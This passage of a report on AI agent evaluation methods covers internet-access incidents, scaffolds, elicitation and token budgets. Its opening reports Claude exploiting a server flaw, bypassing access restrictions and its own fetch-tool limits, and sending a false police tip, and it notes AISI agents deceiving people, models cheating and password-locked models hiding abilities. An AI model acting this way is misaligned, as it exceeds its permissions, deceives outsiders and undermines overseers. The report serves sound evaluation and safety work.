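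Anthropic did find milder cases, which it described on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the impact minimal. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that one of the cases was a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder.

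In October, Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its safeguards and monitoring would stop such behaviour. It had already disconnected some of its riskiest cyber tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes one such safeguard, a classifier that monitors for unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The October decision suggests that Anthropic did not yet consider such safeguards proven, although some of the behaviour may predate the classifier.

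Many of these cases began with a task that the agent could not complete as intended. AISI found that a faulty prompt in some runs had led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. In two of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target and looked elsewhere. Many of the October cases also involved ambiguous or impossible tasks. A broken task produces a score of zero that the evaluator may misread, and if the agent has internet access, the task can also push it towards systems outside the test. However, some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

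### Who approves access, and who answers for it

The AISI incident could happen only because AISI had opened the network and was using models whose developers had let it switch off the cyber filters. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did in the incidents it disclosed in July. Each choice is defensible in a test of maximum ability, but combining them is dangerous, so it makes sense for the evaluator and the developer to approve the combination jointly, in writing, before the first run. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding the finer network controls that its other evaluations already had to its cyber tests, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

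Approving a network setting does not help if the sandbox is configured differently. In the Irregular environments, both companies thought the network was closed. Someone has to try to connect from inside the sandbox before each evaluation. An evaluator who invents a company should also check that no real company has the same name.

Liability is less settled. The evaluator runs the agent and controls the network, a contractor may have built the environment, and the developer supplied the model. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, and it is helping the affected organisations repair their systems. This is a policy for preventing repeats, not an acceptance of legal liability. AISI notified the platform and the people its agents had contacted. Neither organisation's account covers compensation.

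Laws against breaking into computers generally require intent, so they are hard to apply when an evaluator believed the sandbox was sealed. A civil negligence claim seems more likely. Such a claim is stronger now than it was in June 2026, because any evaluator who opens the network has read about these incidents. A government institute can absorb the cost of a lawsuit more easily than a small non-profit. If contracts leave the risk with the evaluator, small evaluators will tend to test offline regardless of the scientific merits.

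### Whether an offline test can support a claim about real ability

The argument against testing offline is that an agent may fail for lack of one page of documentation, which the people a developer worries about will have. A sealed sandbox also cannot show how well an agent deceives strangers, rents servers or hides its traffic. AISI's incident supports this view. AISI had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and it saw them because the network was open.

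Passing a test offline is better evidence of an agent's ability than passing it online, because the agent could not have copied the answer from the web. Much of what an honest worker gets from the internet is predictable. With a good mirror of packages, manuals and security tools, an agent lacks mainly obscure pages and live services, and the evaluator can simulate some of those services. Evaluators can measure how much the remaining gap matters by running a sample of tasks with and without internet access, under close supervision, and discarding the runs in which the agent copied a solution.

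Whether a test needs internet access depends on the claim it is meant to support. If a developer wants to show that a model can write working attack code, an offline test with a mirror is enough, and probably preferable. If the developer wants to show that a model cannot do so, it needs to add a safety margin at least as large as the measured gap and remeasure that gap for each generation of models, because stronger models may make better use of the web. An offline test gives little support to a claim that a model could not run a fraud or spread between machines on the open internet. Simulations can narrow that uncertainty, but they depend on the evaluator's guesses about how people outside would react.

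## Scaffolds and the work of eliciting capability

Two evaluators who give a model the same tools and network access can still get different scores if their scaffolds differ. Programmers have organised the exchange between model and sandbox in several ways, mostly in response to failures they saw in earlier agents.

### The main designs

The run described in the first section used the simplest design, ReAct (for "reasoning and acting"), which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023. The model reasons, takes one action, reads the result and repeats. This lets it see when its script crashes, which it couldn't do if it had to write its whole answer in one go. However, a ReAct scaffold carries out whatever the model proposes and keeps all of it in the transcript.

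On a long task, carrying out every action an agent proposes is risky. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance at each step of making a mistake it can't undo, such as deleting a file it needs. Its chance of completing forty steps without such a mistake is 0.98^40, or about 45%. Halving the risk per step to 1% raises that chance to about 67%.

Triframe, which METR originally built for OpenAI's o1-preview, reduces the risk by making the model choose among several actions. An advisor (a separate call to the model) suggests a strategy, several actors each propose a next action in parallel, several raters compare the proposals, and the scaffold executes the highest-rated one (METR, 2026). The gain depends on the raters detecting flaws in the proposals. If the model misinterprets the task, all the actors will probably share the error and the raters will approve it. Each step also takes several model calls,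 whereas ReAct takes one.

Compaction keeps a long run within the context window and saves tokens by having the model summarise the older part of the transcript and continue from the summary. In the first section's example, the model read 820,000 tokens over forty steps. If the scaffold replaces the first twenty steps with a 2,000-token summary, the total falls to about 480,000, including the call that writes the summary.

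The summary may leave out something the agent needs later. METR's 2024 guidelines list this as a common agent failure, along with summaries so long that the agent runs out of space anyway. The guidelines class both as tradeoffs, because a length that suits one task is wrong for another.

A scaffold can also cut old material mechanically instead of summarizing it. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two versions of one scaffold on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a context window of 20,480 tokens and 480 seconds per attempt. One version sent the model the full conversation. The other shortened older tool results as the window filled, and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72, and three other models improved with the same settings. Lewis changed two things at once, so it is unclear how much the shortening contributed.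 The window was about a tenth the size of those on many current models, so the gain would probably be smaller in an ordinary test.

Developers sell their own scaffolds as coding assistants. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a loop, but the main agent can start subagents to search a body of code or plan the next steps, which keeps long searches out of the main agent's transcript. Both products give the model much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds do, including one to keep a to-do list on long tasks so that it doesn't lose track of what remains. Each company has also tuned its product to its own models.

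Other scaffolds divide a task among several agents. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested a design in which a planner splits the task into subtasks, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater reviews the progress and either asks for revisions or declares the task finished. The rater is meant to catch wrong answers that the agent would otherwise accept. The paper also tested a simpler design for agents that start work before thinking the task through. The model first writes a plan without access to any tools, and then a fresh prompt gives the plan to an executor. The plan can be badly wrong because the model writes it before opening any files.

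There is some evidence that checking helps. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found that agents that explicitly verified their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This is only a correlation, and agents may find it easier to check their work on tasks they were going to solve anyway.

### Elicitation as a procedure

An evaluator cannot tell from a description which of these designs will suit a new model. METR's 2024 guidelines give a procedure for finding out, and its current practice follows the same outline.

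The evaluator first sets aside a small development set of tasks and a separate, larger test set for final measurement. It starts from the best scaffold available, which must at least let the model reason, use a command line and handle tasks longer than its context window. It then runs the development tasks, reads the failed runs and sorts them by cause. For example, if the agent submits answers without checking them despite having plenty of tokens left, the evaluator can change the scaffold to display the remaining tokens and prompt the agent to check. The evaluator fixes all the spurious failures it finds, tries to reduce the others by improving the scaffold or training the model further, and runs the tasks again.

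Under the guidelines, the evaluator can move on to the test set once it has dealt with every major type of failure, or once it has dealt with the five most important and new types keep appearing in their place. It may still repair spurious failures at that stage, but any real ones that remain count against the model. A reviewer can later check the procedure by reading the failed test runs and the evaluator's explanation of each.

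This work takes skilled people a long time, so some models get more of it than others. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon paper and did less for the rest.

The development set has to be separate from the test set to guard against overfitting. An evaluator who tries many scaffolds will find one that does well on the development tasks partly by luck. If twenty scaffolds each have a 50% chance of solving any given task, the best of them will solve about eight of ten development tasks on average. The evaluator might then report a success rate of 80% for an agent whose true rate is 50%. On new tasks, the score would fall back to about 50%. Scores also fall on new tasks when someone has written a prompt around a quirk of one development task.

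METR treats a development score well above the test score as a warning sign, especially if the agent fails in different ways on the two sets. It suggests also testing a version of the agent that is less closely fitted to the development tasks, in case the tuning has made the agent worse at everything else. METR also worries about evaluators who want a low score. It says their decisions about which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total, and it treats a noticeable drop as evidence of gaming. To test the elicitation procedure, METR suggests trying it on a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. Good elicitation should recover the ability without the password.

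The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, citing AISI, recommends splitting test items into three sets. An evaluator explores by hand on two to five items, tunes on 70–80% of the items, and reports results on the remaining 20–30%, which must stay unseen during tuning. The guidance does not formally cover agent tests, although the Network says many of its practices apply to them. The proportions are a problem for agents because a suite of 100 tasks leaves only about 25 for the reported score. With one run per task and a success rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 20 percentage points either way. METR instead reserves most of its tasks for the test, which gives a more precise score for a less thoroughly tuned agent. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more.

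AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, treats each attempt to improve an agent as an experiment. Researchers establish a baseline, choose a specific type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They must also watch for data leakage, in which test material reaches the tuning stage, and for differences between the tuning and test tasks. They then report their results in a common format and include the changes that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

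Suppose a researcher adds a rater to a ReAct agent, also fixes a badly worded prompt, and sees the score rise by ten points. Comparing the new score with the old one can't show how much of the gain came from the rater. The baseline has to be the same agent with the corrected prompt and no rater, run on the same tasks.

The protocol advises researchers who write prompts and build scaffolds to find and fix egregious failures, make sure the agent uses its tools appropriately, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. AISI still describes the more intuitive parts of this work as evolving norms. It justifies the effort by citing research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have. AISI also uses these experiments to estimate what attackers with different levels of skill and computing power could get out of a model, so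 weaker scaffolds are worth testing too.

A scaffold can also bring out behaviour that the evaluator doesn't want. After its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, METR said that a scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can influence how often a model cheats. An instruction to keep trying until the tests pass might therefore lead to more correct solutions but also more cheating.

### METR's scaffolds against Codex and Claude Code

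In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, and estimated the model's 50% time horizon at less than an hour. In METR's scaffold, the same model had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes.

The comparison is seriously flawed because METR's infrastructure did not allow it to run Codex on exactly the same tasks, although METR expected the two sets to be reasonably comparable. METR called the finding preliminary. The Codex figure is below 75 minutes, the lower bound of the main result's 95% confidence interval, so Codex probably was worse on these tasks, but the size of the difference is unreliable. METR also tried a simple scaffold with automatic compaction. It too did worse than METR's own scaffold, but METR had spent much less time refining the simple one.

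METR's 2026 comparison used its newer task suite to measure Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in METR's own ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's own Triframe scaffold. METR then used bootstrapping, which means resampling the data many times and recalculating the result each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

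The transcripts suggest why the products gained so little. GPT-5 ended many Codex runs by offering to do more work, although there was no user to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. In another task, which limited the number of queries to a function, it repeatedly used most of them in an automated script that failed to print the results. METR points out that people mostly use these products interactively and often check the agent's work, whereas agents get no human help on METR's tasks.

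METR's 2024 guidelines count some of these failures as spurious, specifically waiting for a person to confirm something and assuming that a human will do part of the task. METR fixed a few problems in the products' setup, such as a scorer that rejected correct answers containing stray spaces, and thought that extra prompting against giving up early might improve performance moderately. The test therefore compared scaffolds METR knew well with products it had adapted only lightly. METR also said that the GPT-5-Codex model, which it didn't test, might be much better suited to Codex than GPT-5 is, though it doubted that the time horizon would more than double.

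The blog post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's scaffold is almost certainly worse than the commercial products, and that METR's chart therefore missed a jump in real-world ability in late 2025. METR's comparison is evidence against this for two models on one kind of task, but the critic's view holds up well on a different benchmark.

That benchmark is CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the computational results of published research. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team had tested Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, a scaffold built specifically for these tasks. A week later Nicholas Carlini, who was not on the team, told them that a scaffold using Claude Code did far better. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the team spent three days checking his results and then agreed.

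The leaderboard's page on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a score of 42% in CORE-Agent and 33% in a general-purpose scaffold. Its page on *Claude Code* lists 78% for the same model, at about half the cost of the CORE-Agent run. Moving from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score by 36 percentage points. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42% in Claude Code, so changing the model added as much as changing the scaffold. The leaderboard's team also corrected some grading errors by hand and declared the benchmark solved.

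Neither a developer's scaffold nor one designed for the benchmark is necessarily the strongest. METR's 2024 guidelines recommend running several versions of an agent and reporting the one that performs best, or explaining why the chosen versions should do best. The evaluator should choose the version using the development set, to avoid rewarding luck. The best scaffold can differ between models from the same generation. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

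### The same models in several scaffolds

In a broader comparison, Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. On two benchmarks they compared a specialised scaffold with a general-purpose one that used the same prompts and tools across benchmarks. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and in 11 of 12 on a set of software bugs. The general-purpose one was cheaper in 20 of the 24.

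Which scaffold worked better also depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a test of how well agents use websites, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Using either scaffold for every model would have favoured one developer.

Kapoor and colleagues also found serious bugs in the scaffolds. One scaffold, supplied with a customer-service benchmark, had actual test examples in its prompt. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs and had to discard the results. On another benchmark, the task instructions required agents to return a blank answer if they could not find the information, while the scaffold's instructions required them to return an answer and mark it as false in a separate field. Some models explained why they were abstaining, and the scorer treated the explanation as an answer.

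In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found much smaller differences in accuracy when they ran two Chinese models in three open-source scaffolds on the same 50 command-line tasks.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, tasks solved | MiniMax M2.5, tasks solved | Tokens per solved task (Qwen / MiniMax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 / 37,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 / 1,547,000 |
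| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 / 843,000 |

With only 50 tasks, most of the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. Vats and Golev also gave all three scaffolds nearly identical instructions and stopped every attempt after 15 minutes, which probably removed much of the usual difference between scaffolds.

The paper reports a fortyfold difference in token use between Goose and OpenCode, but that figure looks doubtful. Goose's total for Qwen is roughly 750 tokens per turn, too few to cover even the instructions, let alone a growing transcript. Its count probably leaves out most of the tokens the model re-reads each turn, and the paper lists differences in token accounting among the likely causes of the gap. The difference between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, less than twofold, is more believable. It still matters to evaluators, because a token budget that is ample in one scaffold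 may be too small in another.

How runs failed also depended on the scaffold. In OpenHands-SDK, 14 of 100 runs ended with the agent accepting a wrong solution, while none of the 200 runs in Goose and OpenCode did. When two models fail in the same way in one scaffold but not in another, the scaffold is a likely cause, and an evaluator reading transcripts should suspect a spurious failure.

Starace registered his predictions before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. He ran five models in three scaffolds (ReAct, the planner-actor-rater team and the planner-then-executor design) on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web searches, files and multi-step reasoning. The largest gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two difficulty levels.

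Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. At the harder level, the opposite was true among Anthropic's models, and Opus gained most from the structured designs. The team of agents beat ReAct for the Claude models but not for GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini did best with a separate plan, which was also the cheapest combination. If Starace is right, evaluators can't expect this dependence to fade as models improve.

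The 28-point gap needs several qualifications. A software defect interrupted many of the Claude runs, mostly in the structured scaffolds. Starace excluded those runs, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. His ReAct agent also had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor, so part of the difference may come from the tools. Finally, the gap between the best and worst of three scores cannot be negative, so chance alone would produce some gap between equally good scaffolds. The 36-point gap on CORE-Bench is harder to dismiss, although the leaderboard's team did not build either scaffold for a controlled experiment.

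### What developers know and evaluators do not

Before an outside evaluator receives a model, the developer has usually spent months with it and learned which prompts, tools and settings make it perform well. The evaluator may have two weeks. If it misses an important technique, its results won't show the omission.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks) when the scaffold used compaction. An evaluator whose scaffold lacked it would have underestimated the model. METR got a poor result with a simple compaction scaffold, so the finding doesn't carry over to every model and task. As well as naming the technique, a developer can tell an evaluator which implementation works and on what kind of task.

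OpenAI says it now gives evaluators specific guidance on getting the best performance from its models. It also asks capability evaluators to run at least one baseline in Codex, which it calls a "common floor", because users are likely to work through that interface. This is a reasonable minimum, but Codex would be a poor choice as the only scaffold, since METR found it no better than METR's own scaffolds and possibly much worse. OpenAI also suggests Codex as an example of a shared scaffold for comparing different systems, but a product tuned to OpenAI's models may put other companies' models at a disadvantage.

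METR addresses the information gap with an assurance checklist, a set of questions about the model and the company that the developer answers in writing. METR first used it in its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that its measurements were not misleading. The public cannot fully judge the answers. Lucas Sato of METR wrote in a forum reply that METR removed details and specific language about the checklist from the published report, and that none of its redactions affected the conclusions.

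For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI the checklist on 5 November 2025, a day after getting access to an early version of the model. METR received answers to the most critical parts on 10 November and published a summary. OpenAI said it had shared with METR any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, and had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities. It also said that METR's measurements fitted the trend expected from growth in training compute, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. METR did not independently verify any of this, and says its assessment assumes the statements are true.

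The checklist still has value. Someone at the company has to ask colleagues what they know, and a false answer would be a written lie to a specific party. The checklist also shows readers which of METR's conclusions depend on OpenAI's word, including METR's confidence that no better scaffold would change its risk assessment.

The statement about techniques is weaker than it appears, because it covers only those that OpenAI knows make a drastic difference. A company with three unshared techniques that each lengthen the time horizon by 20% could truthfully say that none of them is drastic, yet compounded they would lengthen it by about 73%. The person answering may also not know about a technique that another team is using, and the company may not have looked hard for techniques in the areas that worry the evaluator. OpenAI's knowledge could also go out of date within the six months covered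 by METR's forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

An evaluator can test some of this without access to the company's internal work. If it runs a benchmark and scores much lower than the developer's published result, it has probably missed something. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends making such comparisons early, on the exploratory tasks. These comparisons don't help with private tasks or with abilities the developer has never measured.

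METR's 2024 guidelines also ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and suggest checking this by having another team try to find one. Carlini did this for CORE-Bench and overturned the published score in about a week. For a dangerous capability, the check would ideally happen before release, while the developer can still change its safeguards. But usually only the developer and a few chosen evaluators have access to the model then.

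## How token budgets change measured capability

A better scaffold is little help to an agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a task. The benefit of a larger budget varies widely between tests and models.

### Where the tokens go

In ordinary use, nearly all the tokens an agent consumes come from re-reading the transcript. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their own work. Re-read context made up about 95% of the roughly 55 billion tokens. In the median step, the model re-read 119,000 tokens, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. A budget of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI uses to track trends, covers only about 20 steps of that size.

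The number of steps also grows more slowly than the budget. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the transcript and the model rereads the whole transcript every time, 2.5 million tokens last for about 70 steps and 5 million for about 100, so doubling the budget adds only about 40% more steps. Compaction eases this by keeping the transcript short. If the scaffold summarises whenever the transcript reaches 130,000 tokens, 50 million tokens last for about 750 steps, and beyond that point doubling the budget roughly doubles the steps.

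Evaluators also differ in which tokens they count, so their caps are not always comparable. AISI's budgets cover everything the model reads and writes, while some benchmarks limit only the output. In the developers' sessions, about one token in 300 was output, so at that ratio a cap of 100,000 output tokens would allow about 30 million tokens in total.

A token cap that is too low can reduce a score to nearly zero. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), an agent limited to 115,000 output tokens passed 1 of 48 runs that asked it to build a simulation, because it used up its budget before writing anything. With 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62.

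### The capability curve

A score at one token budget doesn't show how an agent's performance changes with more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) recommends reporting a capability curve, which plots an agent's success rate against its token budget. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on the agent's capability. AISI is also working on "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that a model no longer solves new tasks.

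Evaluators can plot success rate against token budget from one set of runs. McFadyen and colleagues gave every run the highest budget and noted how many tokens the agent had used when it first reached its best answer. The run then counts as a success only at budgets of at least that many tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, recommends this method because comparing each run with a shortened version of itself removes chance differences between separate attempts.

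Cutting off transcripts from large-budget runs to estimate scores at smaller budgets probably gives estimates that are too low. An agent that knows it has 2 million tokens can work faster, skip checks and submit early. An agent with 50 million has no reason to, so it may have achieved less by the 2 million mark. METR's reminder to submit raises some models' scores just before the limit, which suggests the same effect.

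AISI and Irregular found a simple pattern in the curves for cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In symbols,

$$S(B) = S_0 + g \log_2\left(\frac{B}{B_0}\right)$$

where *S*₀ is the success rate at a starting budget *B*₀ and *g* is the gain per doubling.

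AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That 25-fold increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so the success rate would rise by an average of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling.

| Token budget | Doublings from 2M | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2M | 0 | 5% |
| 4M | 1 | 10% |
| 10M | 2.3 | 17.5% |
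| 32M | 4 | 26.5% |
| 50M | 4.6 | 30% |
| 100M | 5.6 | 35% |

An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would report 17.5%. If the developer had promised stronger safeguards at 20%, the model would seem to be below the line, although a user willing to spend 50 million tokens would get it well past. The last row extends the rule beyond AISI's example and shows that further gains take increasingly more tokens, with the 5.4 points after 50 million tokens requiring another 50 million.

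The rule of a steady gain per doubling of the token budget can hold only over part of the range. Extrapolated, it puts this model's success rate at zero at about 1 million tokens and at 100% at about 400 billion. Between those budgets, one would expect a steady gain if the suite's tasks need widely different amounts of work. If as many solvable tasks need 2 to 4 million tokens as need 4 to 8 million, and so on up the scale, each doubling brings the same number of tasks within reach. If no solvable task needs more than 5 million tokens, the curve is flat from there on, however capable the model. The shape of a capability curve therefore depends on the evaluator's choice of tasks as well as on the model.

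### Cyber tests at 50 million tokens and more

For the March study, AISI and Irregular each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns with a similar technique, or roughly 65 million tokens by the arithmetic above. Success rates rose for both older and newer models, but more for the newer ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

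AISI says that until late 2025 larger token budgets had rarely changed results, because agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. It cautions that the new finding comes only from cyber tasks, that the samples were too small for precise success rates, and that it could not say how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the models.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* evaluates seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the token budget and did not level off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%. According to the abstract, the operator needs no particular technical skill to get these gains. Building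 a better scaffold takes expertise, but any attacker with money can raise a token limit, which is a good reason for safety tests to use large budgets.

### The same protocol on seven benchmarks

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, tested how far these findings extend beyond hacking. Their main experiment ran six models, three generations each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, on five benchmarks. They added earlier AISI data from 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where ten models had up to 50 million tokens, and from The Last Ones, the company-network range, where five models had up to 100 million. The study covers twelve models in all.

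Every agent used the same ReAct scaffold with compaction and made five attempts at each task. In the main experiment, the researchers ran two versions of each test, one that told the agent after every submission whether its answer was correct and one that confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Agents could submit up to 999 times, but a second model ended the run once three answers in a row meant the same thing. A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the agent later submitted a different answer.

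The table gives the average gain from raising the usual published budget to the researchers' cap. Where published budgets vary, the baseline is the top of the range.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget | Cap | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line work | 0.9M–7.3M | 10M | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 0.5M–16M | 30M | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1M | 10M | 11.7 |
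| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 |

The software results look much flatter here than in AISI's July post, which reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. Most of the difference comes from the two comparisons starting at different token budgets. Performance on Terminal-Bench improves a lot up to about 7 million tokens and little after that, so an evaluator with a cap of 1 million would miss a great deal of the improvement.

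McFadyen and colleagues also checked whether each curve had levelled off by the cap. On Terminal-Bench and the capture-the-flag tasks, every model was still improving by their criterion, which is a gain of 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling. This is generous, since it requires a rise of only 0.3 points over that doubling. Each Terminal-Bench curve rests on 430 runs, so two late successes would be enough to meet the criterion. The average gain on FrontierMath is large, but it is based on only twelve tasks, so one task solved or missed in every run moves the score by more than 8 points.

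When agents got no feedback, over 90% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench stopped because the agent kept giving the same answer. These runs ended with tokens left, so a larger budget could not have helped them under this protocol. On Terminal-Bench, about a third of the runs without feedback used the entire 10 million tokens.

Newer models gained more from large budgets, mainly because they solved tasks that older models never solved and solved them more consistently. They also needed fewer output tokens per solved task on four of the six benchmarks the researchers could compare. AISI notes in its July post, however, that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

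### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 50 million tokens for a task can let the agent make one long attempt, or five attempts of 10 million each and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. In AISI's illustration, the long attempt succeeds 30% of the time and a 10-million-token attempt succeeds 17.5% of the time. If the 17.5% chance applies to every task, at least one of five independent attempts will succeed 62% of the time. But if the agent always solves 17.5% of the tasks and never solves the others, repeated attempts add nothing and the single long attempt does better. Evaluators can't tell which case applies from the average success rate, so they need results for each task.

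McFadyen and colleagues used their transcripts to compare one run at the full cap with ten runs of a tenth of the length.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9M–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23M–30M |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 66% | 72% | 5M–10M |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 0.2M |
| HealthBench Hard | 50% | 78% | 0.02M |

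Splitting a token budget into short attempts works much better than one long run when the agent only has to answer a question. When it has to build something step by step, short attempts match one long run only if each is long enough to make progress. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath the three newest did better with one long run.

The ten-run scores reflect a model's usefulness only when someone can pick out the successful attempt. A hacker can tell which attempt worked because the break-in either succeeds or fails, but a patient with ten different medical answers cannot tell which one is right, so HealthBench's 78% is weak evidence of how useful the model would be.

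*SEAR* (2026), a study of agents that write programs for robots, suggests that the choice between one long session and several short attempts depends on whether a model usually reaches its first success within the length of a short attempt. Two models that succeeded early did slightly better with the best of three 40-minute attempts than with one two-hour session, by 1.6 and 2.8 points. Models that needed more than 40 minutes lost 5 to 24 points when the researchers split the two hours.

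In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tried to find when an agent would do better to start afresh. They gave four commercial coding agents 100 million tokens per session on fourteen open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly, where every submission gets a score and there is always room for improvement. They rated each agent at each budget using Elo, the chess rating system based on who beats whom.

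Independent attempts provide a baseline for judging how well an agent uses a larger budget. If an agent makes eleven independent attempts, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the first ten beats the last with odds of ten to one, which correspond to 400 points on the Elo scale. An agent that gains more than 400 points when its budget grows tenfold is therefore building on its earlier work, and one that gains less would do better to start over. Several agents started above that rate, but when results were pooled across all the problems, every agent had fallen below it by the largest budgets.

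On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues used the crossing point to divide 100 million tokens into three sessions. This beat a single long session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. An evaluator who tests only one long session and many short ones could therefore miss the best use of a budget.

### What happens to the time horizon

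AISI measures a cyber time horizon at 80% success on its capture-the-flag suite. In the July post, it estimates that this horizon rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours at the current frontier when the budget increases from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. For one model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Lyptus Research found a similar effect at 50% success, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

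The 14-hour figure is less certain than the others. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. AISI wrote that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high for it to calculate a horizon. By July it had a statistical method that produced one. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by then, 14 hours is longer than any task in the suite, so the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

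The token budget also affects how fast the frontier seems to move. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. In February, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. If that rate is right, a 60% steeper slope means a doubling every 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. The newest models strongly influence the slope, and their horizons are the hardest to measure, so the 60% figure is less certain than the finding that the trend is steeper at the larger budget.

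### Tokens and human time

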